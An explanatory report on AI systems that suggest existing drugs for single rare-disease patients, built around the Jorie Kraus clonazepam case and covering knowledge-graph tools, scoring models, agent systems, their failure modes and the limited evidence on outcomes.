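# Evaluating AI treatment suggestions for individual patients who have no trial evidence

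## What happens when AI suggests an existing drug for one patient?

Drug repurposing means using a medicine developed for one disease to treat another. Doctors have done it for decades, often after somebody noticed an unexpected effect in a patient. Research groups now also use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to search large collections of biomedical findings for such uses, and some do this for a single patient whose disease has no proven treatment. An AI suggestion is an existing drug that the system proposes for that patient's disease. Pharmacies may already stock the drug, so a doctor can often prescribe it quickly. It is harder to decide whether the doctor should, because for many of these diseases nobody has ever run a trial of that drug or any other.

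One of the best-known cases is Jorie Kraus, a child from Minnesota with a very rare genetic syndrome. In 2025, after an AI search, her doctors at the Mayo Clinic treated the syndrome with clonazepam, a seizure medicine.

### The case of Jorie Kraus

Surgeons delivered Jorie by caesarean section on 8 June 2023, at 33 weeks. She weighed 3 pounds 5 ounces (about 1.5 kg) and spent 73 days in neonatal intensive care. Doctors sequenced her whole genome. *To Jorie, From Oliver*, Polikoff's article in Mayo's own magazine, reports that they found a stretch of 27 genes missing from one copy of chromosome 10. One of these genes was WAC, and losing a working copy of it causes DeSanto-Shinawi syndrome. Children with the syndrome are late to walk and talk, often have low muscle tone, and usually have some degree of intellectual disability.

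People normally have two copies of the WAC gene. Jorie still had one working copy, but one copy makes too little of the protein. A possible treatment was therefore a drug that makes the remaining copy produce more. Even if this succeeded completely, it would make up for only one of her 27 missing genes. Jorie also had five heart defects, and GeneReviews' *WAC-Related Intellectual Disability*, a reference entry for clinicians, warns that larger deletions in this region may cause more severe disability or additional problems, such as heart defects, through the loss of neighbouring genes.

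Published counts of people with the syndrome vary widely. GeneReviews reported 18 in 2017, and Polikoff gives fewer than 30 worldwide. Brighton & Sussex Medical School's *Brighton doctor launches medical research charity inspired by daughter's rare condition* gives about 200. *A new hope*, a feature on the case in the magazine Delayed Gratification, cites an estimate of around 300 from the DESSH Foundation, the families' organisation. The best-sourced figure comes from Simons Searchlight, a research programme that keeps a registry of such conditions. Its guide *WAC-Related Syndrome* reports about 102 people identified in a medical clinic as of 2025. The counts probably differ partly because they cover different things (published cases, clinic diagnoses, families in touch with a foundation) in different years.

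In her first year Jorie had the usual surgery and therapy, but no treatment for the syndrome itself. At twelve months she was behind on every developmental measure. In April 2024 Laura Lambert and Whitney Thompson started a programme at Mayo called BabyFORce to look for treatments for babies like her. Lambert is a biomedical scientist who had already used AI to search for repurposable drugs, and Thompson is a physician training in neonatal medicine and clinical genomics. Delayed Gratification calls Jorie the programme's first patient, but Polikoff calls her its second in Mayo's own magazine, which is more likely to be right about this.

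Lambert and Thompson used an AI system to search approved drugs for any that might raise production of the WAC protein. ovr.news' *AI Helps Treat Newborn's Rare Disease* (2026), a summary of a report by the health news outlet STAT, identifies the system as the Biomedical Data Translator, a US government project that links findings from many databases. Users can ask it questions such as which drugs may raise or lower the activity of a particular gene, according to slides from Research!America (2024).

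The search returned seven candidates. According to Delayed Gratification, clonazepam looked the most promising because it was cheap and easy to get, had an established safety record, and crosses the blood-brain barrier, which keeps many drugs in the bloodstream from reaching the brain. Sarigianopoulos (2025), in *Chromosome 10 deletion treated with an antiseizure medication*, a report for the Minnesota television station KARE 11, instead describes clonazepam as the AI's "top hit". Both accounts may be true, but they leave it unclear how much of the choice came from the system's ranking and how much from the two people who read the list. This matters for deciding who is responsible for the choice.

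The team then grew some of Jorie's skin cells, a type of cell in which WAC is normally very active, and added clonazepam. Levels of the protein rose sharply, and repeated tests gave the same result. Lambert told Polikoff that she was still nervous, because the result could have been a false positive, or the drug might work in a dish but not in a child. Mayo's ethics committees and legal department then reviewed the plan, and Jorie took her first dose on 1 April 2025, aged almost 22 months.

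According to Polikoff, Jorie began "side-traveling" (presumably stepping sideways while holding on to something) on 2 April, was toddling behind a walker after three days, and could get up and down stairs within a week. She also began to speak, though the reports again differ on how well. Polikoff writes of "clear, distinct words", Sarigianopoulos says she was starting to say words, and Delayed Gratification says she began to babble. Mayo Clinic (2025), in an article for clinicians, adds that blood samples showed normal levels of gene expression within one month.

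These observations come from Jorie's parents and the team that treated her, all of whom knew she was taking the drug (an arrangement called open-label treatment). (KARE 11, which made the story widely known, had employed Jorie's mother in its sales department for many years.) It is unclear whether clonazepam caused the changes. According to GeneReviews, most children with the syndrome learn to walk some time after 21 months, and Norman reports in *AI hope for doctor's 'most precious patient'* that the Mayo scientists themselves have stressed that the case is not proof.

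### Off-label use and the missing trial

A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for a particular disease, and usually also for a particular age group, dose and route of administration. This is the drug's approved indication. The FDA first approved clonazepam in 1975, and Cures Within Reach's *Repurposing a Seizure Treatment for DeSanto-Shinawi Syndrome* (2026) lists its common uses as seizures and panic disorder. Prescribing a drug outside its approved indication is called off-label use, which is legal and very common.

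Lambert notes that the drug is already approved and has a safety record in children, and that "we don't have to have that major investment into running a clinical trial". Lambert is right about the law and the cost, but although off-label use doesn't require a trial, doctors still lack the knowledge a trial would have produced. Clonazepam's safety record also needs careful interpretation, because it comes largely from people with seizures or panic disorder, for whom the drug has a known benefit to weigh against its side effects. A child with DeSanto-Shinawi syndrome runs similar risks, but nobody has yet measured the benefit for that condition.

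The standard way to measure it is a randomised trial. For example, the Centre for Human Drug Research's *Clonazepam in ARID1B Evaluation (CARE study)* (2022) is the protocol for a trial of the same drug in a different genetic form of intellectual disability, one caused by changes in the gene ARID1B. Each participant takes clonazepam in one period and a placebo, which contains no active drug, in the other, in random order. The trial is double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the staff know which treatment is being taken until the end.

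Each of these features guards against a particular source of error. Young children develop whether or not they take a drug, so a child who is better in June than in April may have improved only because she is two months older. If half the participants take the placebo first and half take it second, this development affects both treatments equally. Blinding guards against bias from hope. A toddler has no expectations about a medicine, but her parents and therapists do, and they report whether she has said a word.

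So why do so few rare diseases have such trials? One reason is arithmetic. Suppose a drug improves scores on some developmental test by half a standard deviation, which would be a worthwhile effect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a trial that compares two separate groups needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63 people per group,

or 126 in all. That is more than the 102 people whom Simons Searchlight counts in the whole world. A design in which everyone takes both treatments does much better. If each person's two scores correlate at 0.5, about 32 people are enough, provided that the effect of the first treatment has gone before the second begins. Very large effects need fewer still: at one and a half standard deviations, fewer than ten people per group would do. Rarity therefore makes modest benefits very hard to detect, and is much less of an obstacle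 to detecting dramatic ones. At the far end are diseases that may affect only one living person, as CTSA CCOS's *One Patient at a Time* points out, and for them a trial that compares groups is impossible.

Another reason is that a company that pays for a trial of an old generic drug can't expect to earn the cost back from a hundred patients. Rob Galloway, an emergency doctor in Brighton whose daughter has the same syndrome as Jorie, saw the KARE 11 report and later founded a charity to pay for trials "that would otherwise never happen".

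The evidence gap is wider for newborns. US laws passed since 1997 have encouraged or required companies to study new medicines in children, and have led to over 1,000 changes to drug labels. Ward (2024) writes in *Research challenges of drug utilization, data collection, data validation* that newborns have had no significant benefit, and that two thirds of the few drugs studied in newborns under these laws are rarely or never used in neonatal units. As a result, doctors already routinely treat infants off-label. Burnsed and Chavez-Valdez (2025) add in *The effects of emerging and commonly used medications on the developing brain* that the effects of these drugs on the developing brain are often poorly described.

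Trials can still be worthwhile despite these difficulties. *Clonazepam repurposing in ARID1B patients through conventional RCT and N-of-1 trials* (van der Sluijs, Safai Pour and colleagues, 2024) tested clonazepam in the ARID1B disorder with both a conventional randomised trial and single-patient trials.

### Who decides what

Several people make decisions between the AI's search and the patient's first dose, and each of them can stop the process or misdirect it.

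The developer of the AI system, who usually does not meet the patient, decides which data the system uses, how it ranks its answers, and how much of the evidence a user can see.

The analysts decide what to ask. At Mayo, Lambert and Thompson asked for drugs that raise WAC, which committed them to one theory of how to treat the disease and made drugs that might help in some other way unlikely to appear in the results. Analysts also shorten the list. Mayo's procedure removes drugs that may be unsafe for children, then tests the rest on the patient's cells at concentrations the body could plausibly reach. In other cases, the analysts have been parents. Global Genes, a rare-disease charity, describes how two parents, Sermone and Davis, got a handful of candidate drugs for ADNP syndrome from a search run by Matt Might, who was building an AI search engine and had a child with a different rare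 disorder. Sermone and Davis read the papers on each candidate and concluded that low-dose ketamine was worth pursuing.

The treating physician decides whether to prescribe the drug, at what dose, what to monitor and when to stop. The patient cannot legally get the drug unless a prescriber is willing to sign for it. Piccirillo writes in *Repurposed Drug Study in DESSH Syndrome Update* that the design of Mayo's follow-up study may let participants work with their own physicians, if those physicians are willing to prescribe the drug. A pharmacist then checks the dose against the child's weight, looks for interactions with her other medicines, and can question the prescription. At a large hospital, an ethics committee and lawyers may also review the plan, while a family doctor working alone may have nobody to ask.

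The payer, an insurer or a public health system, decides whether to cover the treatment. In Jorie's case, insurance covered none of the process, and Mayo and private donors paid. Clonazepam is cheap, so most of the expense presumably came from the sequencing, the search and the laboratory work. If a drug is expensive, the payer's refusal to cover it could keep the patient from getting it.

Finally, the patient or the parents decide whether to go ahead. The Krauses agreed to enrol Jorie in BabyFORce after her doctors invited them, whereas Galloway watched a video of another child and asked himself how he could get his daughter on the same drug.

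### How the patient's situation changes the decision

The same quality of evidence can be enough for one patient and far too weak for another, because the harm from being wrong differs so much between patients.

Joseph Coates was dying of POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder, and had run out of options. Penn Medicine's *Doctors Told Him He Was Going to Die* recounts how David Fajgenbaum, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a combination of chemotherapy, immunotherapy and steroids that an AI model had generated. Coates took it, became well enough for a stem cell transplant, and is now in remission. A patient like him would die before better evidence arrived, so even a small chance of benefit can justify a harsh treatment. Coates could also weigh that chance for himself. But such a treatment could still shorten a dying patient's remaining time or make his death harder to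 bear.

A stable patient with a chronic disease is in a very different position. The NIH slides that Research!America published give the example of SHINE syndrome, which causes disturbed sleep, low muscle tone, intellectual disability and epilepsy. A search with the Translator suggested that guanfacine may raise the activity of the gene involved. A stable patient can usually wait some months for a laboratory test or a careful comparison with placebo. Slow harms also matter much more than they would for Coates, because the patient might take the drug for decades. The case is therefore stronger both for asking for more evidence before the first dose and for finding out properly afterwards whether the drug has any effect.

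When the patient is a child who cannot consent, somebody else has to accept the risk on her behalf. Her parents know her better than anyone and have every reason to want what is best for her. But they may be desperate, and the doctors who explain the odds to them may have spent months hoping that the drug will work. Waiting may also harm the child. Thompson argues that treatment has more effect the earlier it starts, and if that is right, a toddler could lose development that she can't later recover during a year of gathering evidence. But the rapid brain growth that would make early treatment more effective also makes an unstudied side effect more worrying.

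Patients often fit more than one of these situations. Jorie was a child with a chronic disease that was no longer immediately life-threatening. Oliver Bates, the boy whose illness led Thompson into this work, had WOREE syndrome, an incurable form of epilepsy, and died at 18 months. He was both dying and too young to consent, so a rule written only for dying patients or only for children would have suited him poorly.

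An AI suggestion for any of these patients raises questions about evidence, consent and accountability. How likely is the drug to help, how much should doctors know before the first dose, and how can they tell afterwards whether it worked? What must the patient or the parents understand and agree to when so much is unknown? When a developer, two analysts, a physician, a hospital and a family have each made part of the decision, who is responsible if the drug does harm, or if a child takes it for years without benefit?

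## How does an AI system arrive at a drug?

Before the search for a drug for Jorie Kraus began, Lambert and Thompson had worked out why raising production of the WAC protein might help her. Software could then look for approved drugs that do this. AI systems differ in how much of this reasoning they leave to people. Some look up recorded facts and connect them. Others score every drug against every disease, without needing the user to supply a theory of the disease. The newest read papers and write out an argument for a drug.

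### Searching a graph of recorded facts

Most of these systems rely on a knowledge graph, a database of linked statements such as "drug A inhibits gene B". In every statement, the subject and object are concepts, such as a drug, a gene or a symptom, and the verb comes from a standard list. Because all the statements have the same form, software can join them. If drug A inhibits gene B, and gene B stimulates gene C, then drug A may reduce the activity of gene C, even if no paper mentions A and C together.

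mediKanren is a search tool that works this way. The Hugh Kaul Precision Medicine Institute at the University of Alabama at Birmingham built it under the Biomedical Data Translator, the government project whose system the Mayo team reportedly used. Matt Might, who ran the search for the ADNP parents, helped to design it. Foksinska, Crowder and colleagues (2022), in *The precision medicine process for treating rare disease*, describe how the institute's analysts use it. An analyst first reads up on the patient's gene and works out what the variant does to the protein: it may be inactive, underactive, overactive or toxic. The answer determines whether to search for something that raises the protein's activity or something that lowers it, and the analyst reaches it without mediKanren.

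One patient was a boy with daily seizures, delayed speech and a variant in TMLHE, a gene for an enzyme that the body needs to make carnitine. An earlier report on a patient with a nearby variant suggested that the boy's enzyme didn't work properly and that his carnitine might be low. The analyst asked mediKanren what increases carnitine, and it returned 113 concepts, including levocarnitine, an FDA-approved form of carnitine. The analyst checked the literature, the institute sent a report to the boy's physician, and the physician decided to try it. This is a one-step query, because a single statement ("levocarnitine increases carnitine") connects the drug to the target. The query was easier than finding out that the boy might need carnitine, which the analyst did by reading.

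Two other children had seizures, severe developmental delay and variants in the gene RHOBTB2. They probably had too much RHOBTB2 protein, because the variants lay in a region that helps cells break it down. The analyst therefore looked for something that lowers RHOBTB2. mediKanren returned ten concepts that regulate the gene, none of them drugs. But it did identify another gene, E2F1, that increases RHOBTB2 production, so the analyst ran a second query for anything that lowers E2F1. The analyst filtered the 212 resulting concepts for drugs, sorted them by relevance, and went through them by hand for approved drugs that reach the brain. The analyst chose celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory painkiller that children tolerate well, and both children's physicians decided to try it.

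The effects in the two-step chain combine like multiplied signs. Celecoxib lowers E2F1 (minus) and E2F1 raises RHOBTB2 (plus), so celecoxib should lower RHOBTB2 (minus). This prediction can fail even when every link is true. One link may hold only in certain cells, or the effect may shrink at each step until it is too small to matter. The institute ran into this problem when it used mediKanren to look for COVID-19 drugs. The virus uses a protein called TMPRSS2 to enter lung cells, and male hormones raise its production, so suppressing the hormones should have helped. But when men hospitalized with COVID-19 were given the hormone-suppressing drug degarelix in a trial, their outcomes did not improve.

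mediKanren can also turn up treatments that few papers mention. A young woman with cyclic vomiting syndrome, which causes repeated attacks of severe nausea and vomiting, had already tried the standard drugs. A search for anything that treats or prevents nausea or vomiting returned more than 422 concepts. Ondansetron, a common anti-nausea drug that she had tried, had the most publications behind it. Near the bottom of the list was isopropyl alcohol, with three. The analyst read the papers and found that they concerned inhaling the alcohol through the nose, which the patient could easily try when an attack began. She reported that it helped. Many nurses already knew the trick, as Foksinska and colleagues point out, so the search had recovered a known treatment that her doctors had not offered her.

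The institute deliberately has analysts judge the results instead of ranking them by an automatic score. The analysts export the results to a spreadsheet that links each one to an article, then read the articles. They look at what concentration of the drug the researchers used, whether the evidence came from patients or the laboratory, and how large the effect was. They favour drugs that are easy to get, well absorbed by the body and reasonably safe. The institute's clinicians review the choice before a report goes to the patient's physician. This takes a lot of time, which is one reason other groups have tried to make software do the ranking.

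### Scoring every drug against every disease

Every Cure, a nonprofit that David Fajgenbaum co-founded, uses machine learning to score every drug against every disease. Its *Matrix Project* gives the total as about 60 million drug-disease pairs, and its *2025 Annual Report* gives 75 million.

The software first turns each drug and each disease into a long list of numbers. In one of several methods Every Cure describes, a program takes random walks along the links between concepts in the knowledge graph and gives similar numbers to concepts that appear on the same walks. Two diseases that involve the same genes and symptoms should therefore get similar numbers.

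A second program, the classifier, then takes the numbers for one drug and one disease and sorts the pair into one of three classes. Every Cure's *Modelling* defines them by the examples that train the classifier:

- "treat": known indications, where the drug is an established treatment for the disease
- "not treat": known contraindications, where doctors should avoid the drug in people with the disease
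- "unknown": random pairs, made by taking a known indication and swapping in another drug or disease

The classifier gives every pair a score for each class, and the three scores add up to 1, so a high treat score means the pair resembles known treatments more than contraindications or random pairs. A contraindication is a poor example of a drug that doesn't work, since it usually records a danger. Some of the random pairs may also be undiscovered treatments, in which case the classifier learns to give them low treat scores.

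It is tempting to read a treat score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the drug works, but the number depends on the mix of examples in the training data. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the data contain equal numbers of real treatments and random pairs, and that nine in ten of the pairs that score 0.9 are real treatments. The odds at that score are 9 to 1. Among all possible pairs, however, real treatments are much rarer. If they make up one pair in a thousand, then

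odds of a real treatment = 9 × (1 / 999) ≈ 0.009,

which is a chance of slightly under 1%. Even this corrected figure would only be the chance that the drug is a treatment for the disease in general. Many established treatments help some patients and not others.

A rank tells a doctor even less, because some drug comes first for every disease, including diseases that no existing drug can help. Every Cure also adjusts its ranking to deal with what Every Cure's *Matrix transformation* calls "frequent flyers", drugs or diseases that get high scores almost everywhere. By default, it sorts the pairs by

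0.01 × m^(−0.05) + d^(−0.05) + s^(−0.05),

where m is the pair's position among all pairs, d is the disease's position in the list for that drug, and s is the drug's position in the list for that disease. Each position is a fraction, so 0.001 means the top 0.1%. A pair in the top 0.1% of all three lists gets about 2.84, and the worst possible pair gets 2.01. A drug that scores well for thousands of diseases drops down the order, because most of those diseases have a poor position in its own list. This is a sensible way to decide what to read first, but the result clearly isn't a probability. ARPA-H's *MATRIX*, a page from the US agency that funds the work, nevertheless promises researchers a view of "the probability of efficacy", whereas Every Cure describes the scores as a sign of biological plausibility.

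People still do most of the selection. According to the annual report, Every Cure had assessed about 8,000 opportunities, some of which came from outside experts rather than the model. It had done 99 medical reviews and 16 deeper ones, and had nine active programmes. Every Cure uses the reviewers' feedback to train its ranking software. This should make the ranking agree more closely with the reviewers, which will help patients only if the reviewers are good at telling which drugs work.

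### Diseases with no drugs to learn from

These models can most easily suggest drugs for diseases that resemble treatable ones. For example, the three drugs that Joseph Coates received for POEMS syndrome were already used for multiple myeloma, a similar condition. Suggesting a drug is much harder for a disease like Jorie's, which has no established drug and resembles few well-studied diseases.

Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) introduced TxGNN, an influential drug-repurposing model, in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*. They trained it on a graph of 17,080 diseases that included 9,388 indications and 30,675 contraindications. No drug was approved for 92% of the diseases. For a disease without drugs, TxGNN finds diseases with similar connections in the graph and combines the numbers that represent them with the numbers that represent the original disease, giving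 more weight to the more similar diseases.

Researchers usually test such a model by hiding some of the known treatments at random and checking whether the model ranks them highly. On this test TxGNN scored 0.913, where 1 is perfect, and the best older model scored 0.873. But the test is too easy, because a model trained on data showing that a certain antidepressant treats depression can predict that it also treats obsessive-compulsive disorder, without any information about how either illness works. Huang and colleagues therefore also hid every drug for a whole area of medicine, along with some of the other links. TxGNN beat the older models in all nine areas they tried, though its lead in predicting treatments ranged from 0.5% to 59.3%.

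TxGNN did less well in a later test on rare diseases. *RareAgent* (Qin, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared several systems using data from the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British sequencing programme, and TxGNN got an AUROC of 0.552. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct pair above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The paper presents a rival system, but its explanation for TxGNN's low score is plausible. Graph models pass information along links, so they have little information about a disease with no links to any drug.

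Several successors combine a graph with other methods. *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (2026) introduces DrugKLM, which combines the graph with a language model's reasoning about mechanisms. *IDAP* takes one patient's mutated cancer genes, uses TxGNN's graph to find drugs that act on them, and ranks the drugs by fixed rules. According to Joonan Lab's *Scoring Method*, the final IDAP score combines percentile ranks within that patient's list with bonuses for certain kinds of evidence. The top drug on a list of poor candidates can therefore get as high a percentile as the top drug on a list of good ones.

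### Agents that read papers and build an argument

A large language model is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, such as a literature search or a database, and decide what to do next after seeing each result. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (Seal, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes designs in which one agent divides up the work and others search, calculate or criticise. Several of this review's authors are from companies that build such systems.

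RareAgent ranks candidate drugs for a disease through a debate among AI agents. An "Explorer" proposes the candidates. A "Proponent" searches for supporting evidence and tries to build a complete chain from the drug through its target and a biological pathway to the patient's symptoms. A "Skeptic" looks for counter-evidence and safety problems. Both add their findings to a shared graph, where each piece of evidence is weighted from 0 to 1 and either supports or refutes a candidate. A "Principal Investigator" scores the candidates, sends the other agents to fill gaps in the evidence, and stops the debate when the ranking settles. The weights are the agents' own estimates, so two runs could reasonably differ.

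On the same rare-disease test, RareAgent got an AUROC of 0.662, and 4% of the drugs in its top ten were correct, compared with 2% for TxGNN. If a disease has only one or two correct drugs, even the best possible list of ten is mostly wrong, so the share of correct drugs that made the top ten is a fairer measure. That share was 27% for RareAgent and 12% for TxGNN. But o3-mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in early 2025, reached 26% without any debate, so the debate added very little on this measure. Much stronger models now exist, and an agent that uses one would probably do better.

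*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes how Google's agent system searched 2,300 approved drugs for possible uses in 34 types of cancer. The researchers ranked the proposals by combining the system's review score with a score from DepMap, a database of the genes that cancer cells depend on. Experts then rated the proposals. Experts can weed out nonsense, but they also find some wrong ideas plausible.

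In *Conversational No-code, Multi-agentic Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction with ChatDRex*, Süwer, Bagemihl and colleagues (2025) used 400 artificial queries to test whether their agent picks the right tool, and 174 questions to test whether it retrieves the right facts from a knowledge graph. An agent could get a perfect score on both tests and still propose a useless drug. The tests are still worth running, because an agent that can't look things up correctly is unlikely to reason well from what it finds.

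### How suggestions go wrong

The most dangerous error is probably choosing a drug that acts in the wrong direction. A drug that lowers RHOBTB2 might help a child who has too much of the protein and harm one who has too little. Some methods ignore direction. They measure how close a drug's targets lie to the disease's proteins in a network, and a drug that would worsen the disease may score just as well as one that would treat it. The critical review *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* (Hazra and Anandaram, 2026) argues that a credible candidate needs evidence that it changes the target in the right direction. People can also introduce this error before the search begins, by misjudging what a genetic variant does.

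Vague links make a wrong direction harder to notice. Foksinska and colleagues found statements with "inhibits" or "stimulates" indispensable and statements with "associated with" much less useful, because an association could mean that a drug treats a disease, causes it, or merely appears in the same study. One component of the IDAP score has a related weakness. It counts abstracts that mention a drug along with the patient's disease or genes, so an abstract reporting that the drug failed may count as much as one reporting that it worked.

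Software extracts many of the graph's statements from text. SemMedDB, the Alabama analysts' main source, covers only abstracts, even when the full article is free to read. Abstracts often leave out the dose, the type of cell, or a result that didn't fit. The software also makes mistakes. *DrugReX* describes a graph of 25 million relations whose extraction software had an F1 score of 0.808. F1 combines the share of extracted statements that are correct with the share of real statements that the software finds. If the two shares are about equal and the test sentences were typical, nearly five million of those relations are wrong.

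Failures are also missing from the data. Researchers publish fewer failures than successes, and a graph built from positive statements has no natural way to record that "drug A has no effect on gene B". Drug Target Review's *From fragments to maps* quotes Elaine McVey Houskeeper, whose company EvE Bio measures how drugs interact with their targets, as saying that existing data are "missing confirmed negative activity". This is partly why Every Cure has to use random pairs. *Clinical Trial and Ontology-Derived Positive and Negative Benchmark Datasets for Drug Repurposing* offers negative examples for rare diseases, but its positive examples come from companies' decisions to try a drug in a second disease, which show only that the companies expected the drug to work.

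Language models can also produce fluent but false statements or cite papers that don't exist. Süwer and colleagues try to prevent this by making their agent query a database and by checking its answers against what it retrieved. Such checks won't necessarily catch a retracted paper, because the paper is real and the quotation may be accurate. Also, a statement that software extracted before the retraction stays in the graph until somebody removes it.

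A system can look better than it is if its training data contains the answers to its test. For *VitaGraph* (2025), Madeddu, De Carlo and colleagues cleaned up a widely used repurposing graph of about 5.9 million statements and removed 842,262 duplicate rows. Some duplicates repeated a statement with subject and object reversed, and others listed the same drug under a different identifier. When researchers split such a graph at random, one copy of a fact can land in the training data and the other in the test. *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* (2026) says that its own random split may have inflated its results, because its data on approved uses had no dates. Splitting by date is safer. Every Cure's *Ground Truth Lists* describes a test set of clinical trials from March to September 2023, which suits a graph whose data ends before then. This precaution is harder to take with a language model,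 since its training text may include papers, news stories or forum posts about the treatment it is supposed to discover.

Finally, a drug may work in a dish at a concentration no patient could safely reach. Suppose a drug raises the level of a protein in cells at 10 micromolar, but the highest safe dose produces only 0.5 micromolar in the blood. If blood proteins bind 90% of it, only 0.05 micromolar is free to act, 1/200 of the concentration that worked in cells. Even less may reach the brain. Both the Mayo team and the Alabama analysts pay attention to concentration for this reason.

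### What a doctor needs in order to check a suggestion

A doctor can't check a suggestion that gives only a drug name and a score. The suggestion has to include each step of the reasoning so that the doctor can question each one separately. For celecoxib, the reasoning is that the children's variants leave too much RHOBTB2 protein, E2F1 raises production of that protein, and celecoxib lowers E2F1.

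Each link then needs a source, preferably with the sentence that supports it. RTX-KG2, one of the graphs that mediKanren uses, stores both where it can. The celecoxib case shows why this is useful. For the excess of protein, Foksinska and colleagues cite experiments in fruit flies and reports on patients. For the effect of E2F1, they cite Freeman, Ma and Cress (2008), whose title describes RHOBTB2 as a "mitotic" target of E2F1. This suggests that the link matters when cells divide. Mature nerve cells don't divide, so a doctor might well ask whether E2F1 controls RHOBTB2 in a child's brain. Where Foksinska and colleagues introduce celecoxib, they cite only Dembo, Park and Kharasch (2005), a study of how much of this class of drug reaches the central nervous system. The study helps to show that celecoxib gets into the brain, but it isn't about E2F1. The institute's reports to physicians include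 the relevant publications, so the children's doctors may have seen better evidence for the link between celecoxib and E2F1.

An explanation from a scoring model needs more caution. TxGNN can display the paths in the graph that contributed most to a prediction, and Huang and colleagues showed that these paths drive its output. When they kept only the important links, about 15% of the total, the model's accuracy score barely changed, from 0.890 to 0.886. When they kept only the others, it fell to 0.628. The paths therefore accurately show how the model reached its answer, but they don't establish that the drug acts that way in a patient. The doctor still has to look up the evidence for each link.

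The doctor also needs the rejected alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), a system that proposes drugs for laboratory experiments, shows that software can keep much of this record automatically. Three graph models nominate drugs, at least two of them must agree, and a language model then ranks the candidates. The system stores the path to each target along with the criticisms, the evidence and the gaps. (Agreement between the models is weaker support than it sounds if they share the same graph, because they may also share its errors.)

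Without such a record, a doctor can't tell whether the other candidates were dangerous, ineffective or just less convenient. For example, if a patient with Jorie's syndrome can't safely take clonazepam, the doctor would need to know why the other six drugs that the Mayo search returned weren't chosen.

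## How often do AI-suggested drugs work?

A drug may do nothing for a patient even if the doctor has checked every step of the reasoning behind the suggestion, so it would help to know how often earlier suggestions worked. The best-known evidence comes from patients who were close to death and recovered. We can infer little from these impressive recoveries about the next patient's chances, and in both of the most famous cases people had much of the idea before the AI suggested it.

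### Two patients who recovered

One of the patients is a Canadian surgeon with idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease (iMCD), in which excess inflammatory proteins called cytokines can make several organs fail. The only drug the FDA has approved for iMCD, siltuximab, blocks the cytokine interleukin-6 (IL-6) and works in 40–50% of patients. The surgeon had been through five regimens, and his doctor, Luke Chen, told Greco, of the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine, that treatments would work for a few months before he got worse again. The surgeon was preparing for hospice care when Chen called David Fajgenbaum, who has iMCD himself and runs a laboratory studying it. Fajgenbaum suggested adalimumab, an arthritis drug that blocks a different cytokine, tumour necrosis factor (TNF).

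*Identifying and Targeting TNF Signaling in Idiopathic Multicentric Castleman Disease* (Mumau, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the patient given adalimumab had his blood tests and organ function recover within 60 days. By the time of the paper, he had been in remission for 22 months, his longest since diagnosis. He was still taking other drugs, including one that had recently failed to prevent a relapse, so the remission may depend on the combination. Earlier treatments had also worked for a while, so the length of this remission is stronger evidence that adalimumab helped than the fact that he went into remission. Adalimumab probably helped him, but one patient's result can't show how many others it would help.

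The team's software scored every FDA-approved drug against every disease and ranked adalimumab highest for iMCD after the IL-6 blockers, but Fajgenbaum's laboratory might well have reached the idea without the software. It already had reasons to suspect TNF. Earlier analysis of patients' blood had pointed to it, and the team then found that 43% of a certain type of immune cell from patients made TNF when stimulated, compared with 17% in healthy people. Chen, who treated the surgeon, says that using a TNF blocker "had never crossed my mind", partly because much stronger drugs had failed. The software's ranking and the laboratory's findings may not be fully independent, since the software's graph could have included published work on TNF in this disease.

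The full ranking also looks less impressive than its useful top result, because it placed some very reasonable drugs far down. *A translational approach to identifying and targeting TNF signaling* (Mumau, Irvine and colleagues, 2023), a conference poster about the same patient, lists some of the scores. Adalimumab scored 0.8374, and rituximab, already the second most prescribed drug for iMCD, scored 0.8339. Blocking IL-6 is the standard treatment, but sarilumab, which blocks the IL-6 receptor, came 253rd with 0.7473. Fajgenbaum has been in remission since 2014 on sirolimus, an mTOR inhibitor, but the only mTOR inhibitor on the poster came 177th.

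The other patient, Joseph Coates, was 37 and had POEMS syndrome. He was barely conscious and too ill for the stem cell transplant that might have put him into remission. The proposed drugs seemed "a little bit crazy" to his doctor, Wayne Gao, who feared that they might kill Coates faster, according to passages from a New York Times article posted on an online forum. Gao went ahead because there were no other options and "someone had to be the first to try".

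POEMS syndrome involves abnormal plasma cells, a type of immune cell. According to a Cleveland Clinic article for physicians, doctors already give various combinations of drugs against these cells, including chemotherapy and steroids, to patients who can't tolerate a transplant. The drugs the AI suggested were therefore less surprising than the particular combination, which his own doctor would not have chosen.

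Coates's remission is also weak evidence about that combination, because he then had the transplant. In the largest series of transplants for POEMS syndrome, more than 90% of 59 patients responded, and 75% were alive without their disease progressing after five years. The drugs seem to have made him well enough for a treatment that doctors already knew worked. This may have saved his life, but a patient who can't have a transplant shouldn't expect the same result from the drugs alone.

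### mediKanren's record

The Alabama institute behind mediKanren has come closer to publishing a record of all its cases. Foksinska and colleagues state that its process had helped over 500 families by 2022. Most cases never led to a report for a physician. Sometimes researchers knew too little about the gene. In other cases the search found no drugs, or only unsuitable ones such as toxins or cancer treatments with serious side effects.

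The institute did send physicians a report in over twenty cases, and it confirmed that the physician went ahead with the treatment in more than half of them. If the 500 families are the right starting point, about 4% got as far as a report and at least 2% got as far as a treatment. "Confirmed" here means only that the physician tried the treatment. It doesn't mean that the patient got better. (A family can also benefit without getting a drug, for example if the institute puts them in touch with researchers who study the gene.)

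There is much less information about outcomes. The family of the boy who took levocarnitine reported that he moved better. Foksinska and colleagues call this anecdotal and say that only a full clinical trial could determine whether the supplement works. They don't report whether his daily seizures or delayed speech changed. The young woman with cyclic vomiting reported that her quality of life improved significantly after she began inhaling isopropyl alcohol. Foksinska and colleagues give no outcome for the two children with RHOBTB2 variants who received celecoxib.

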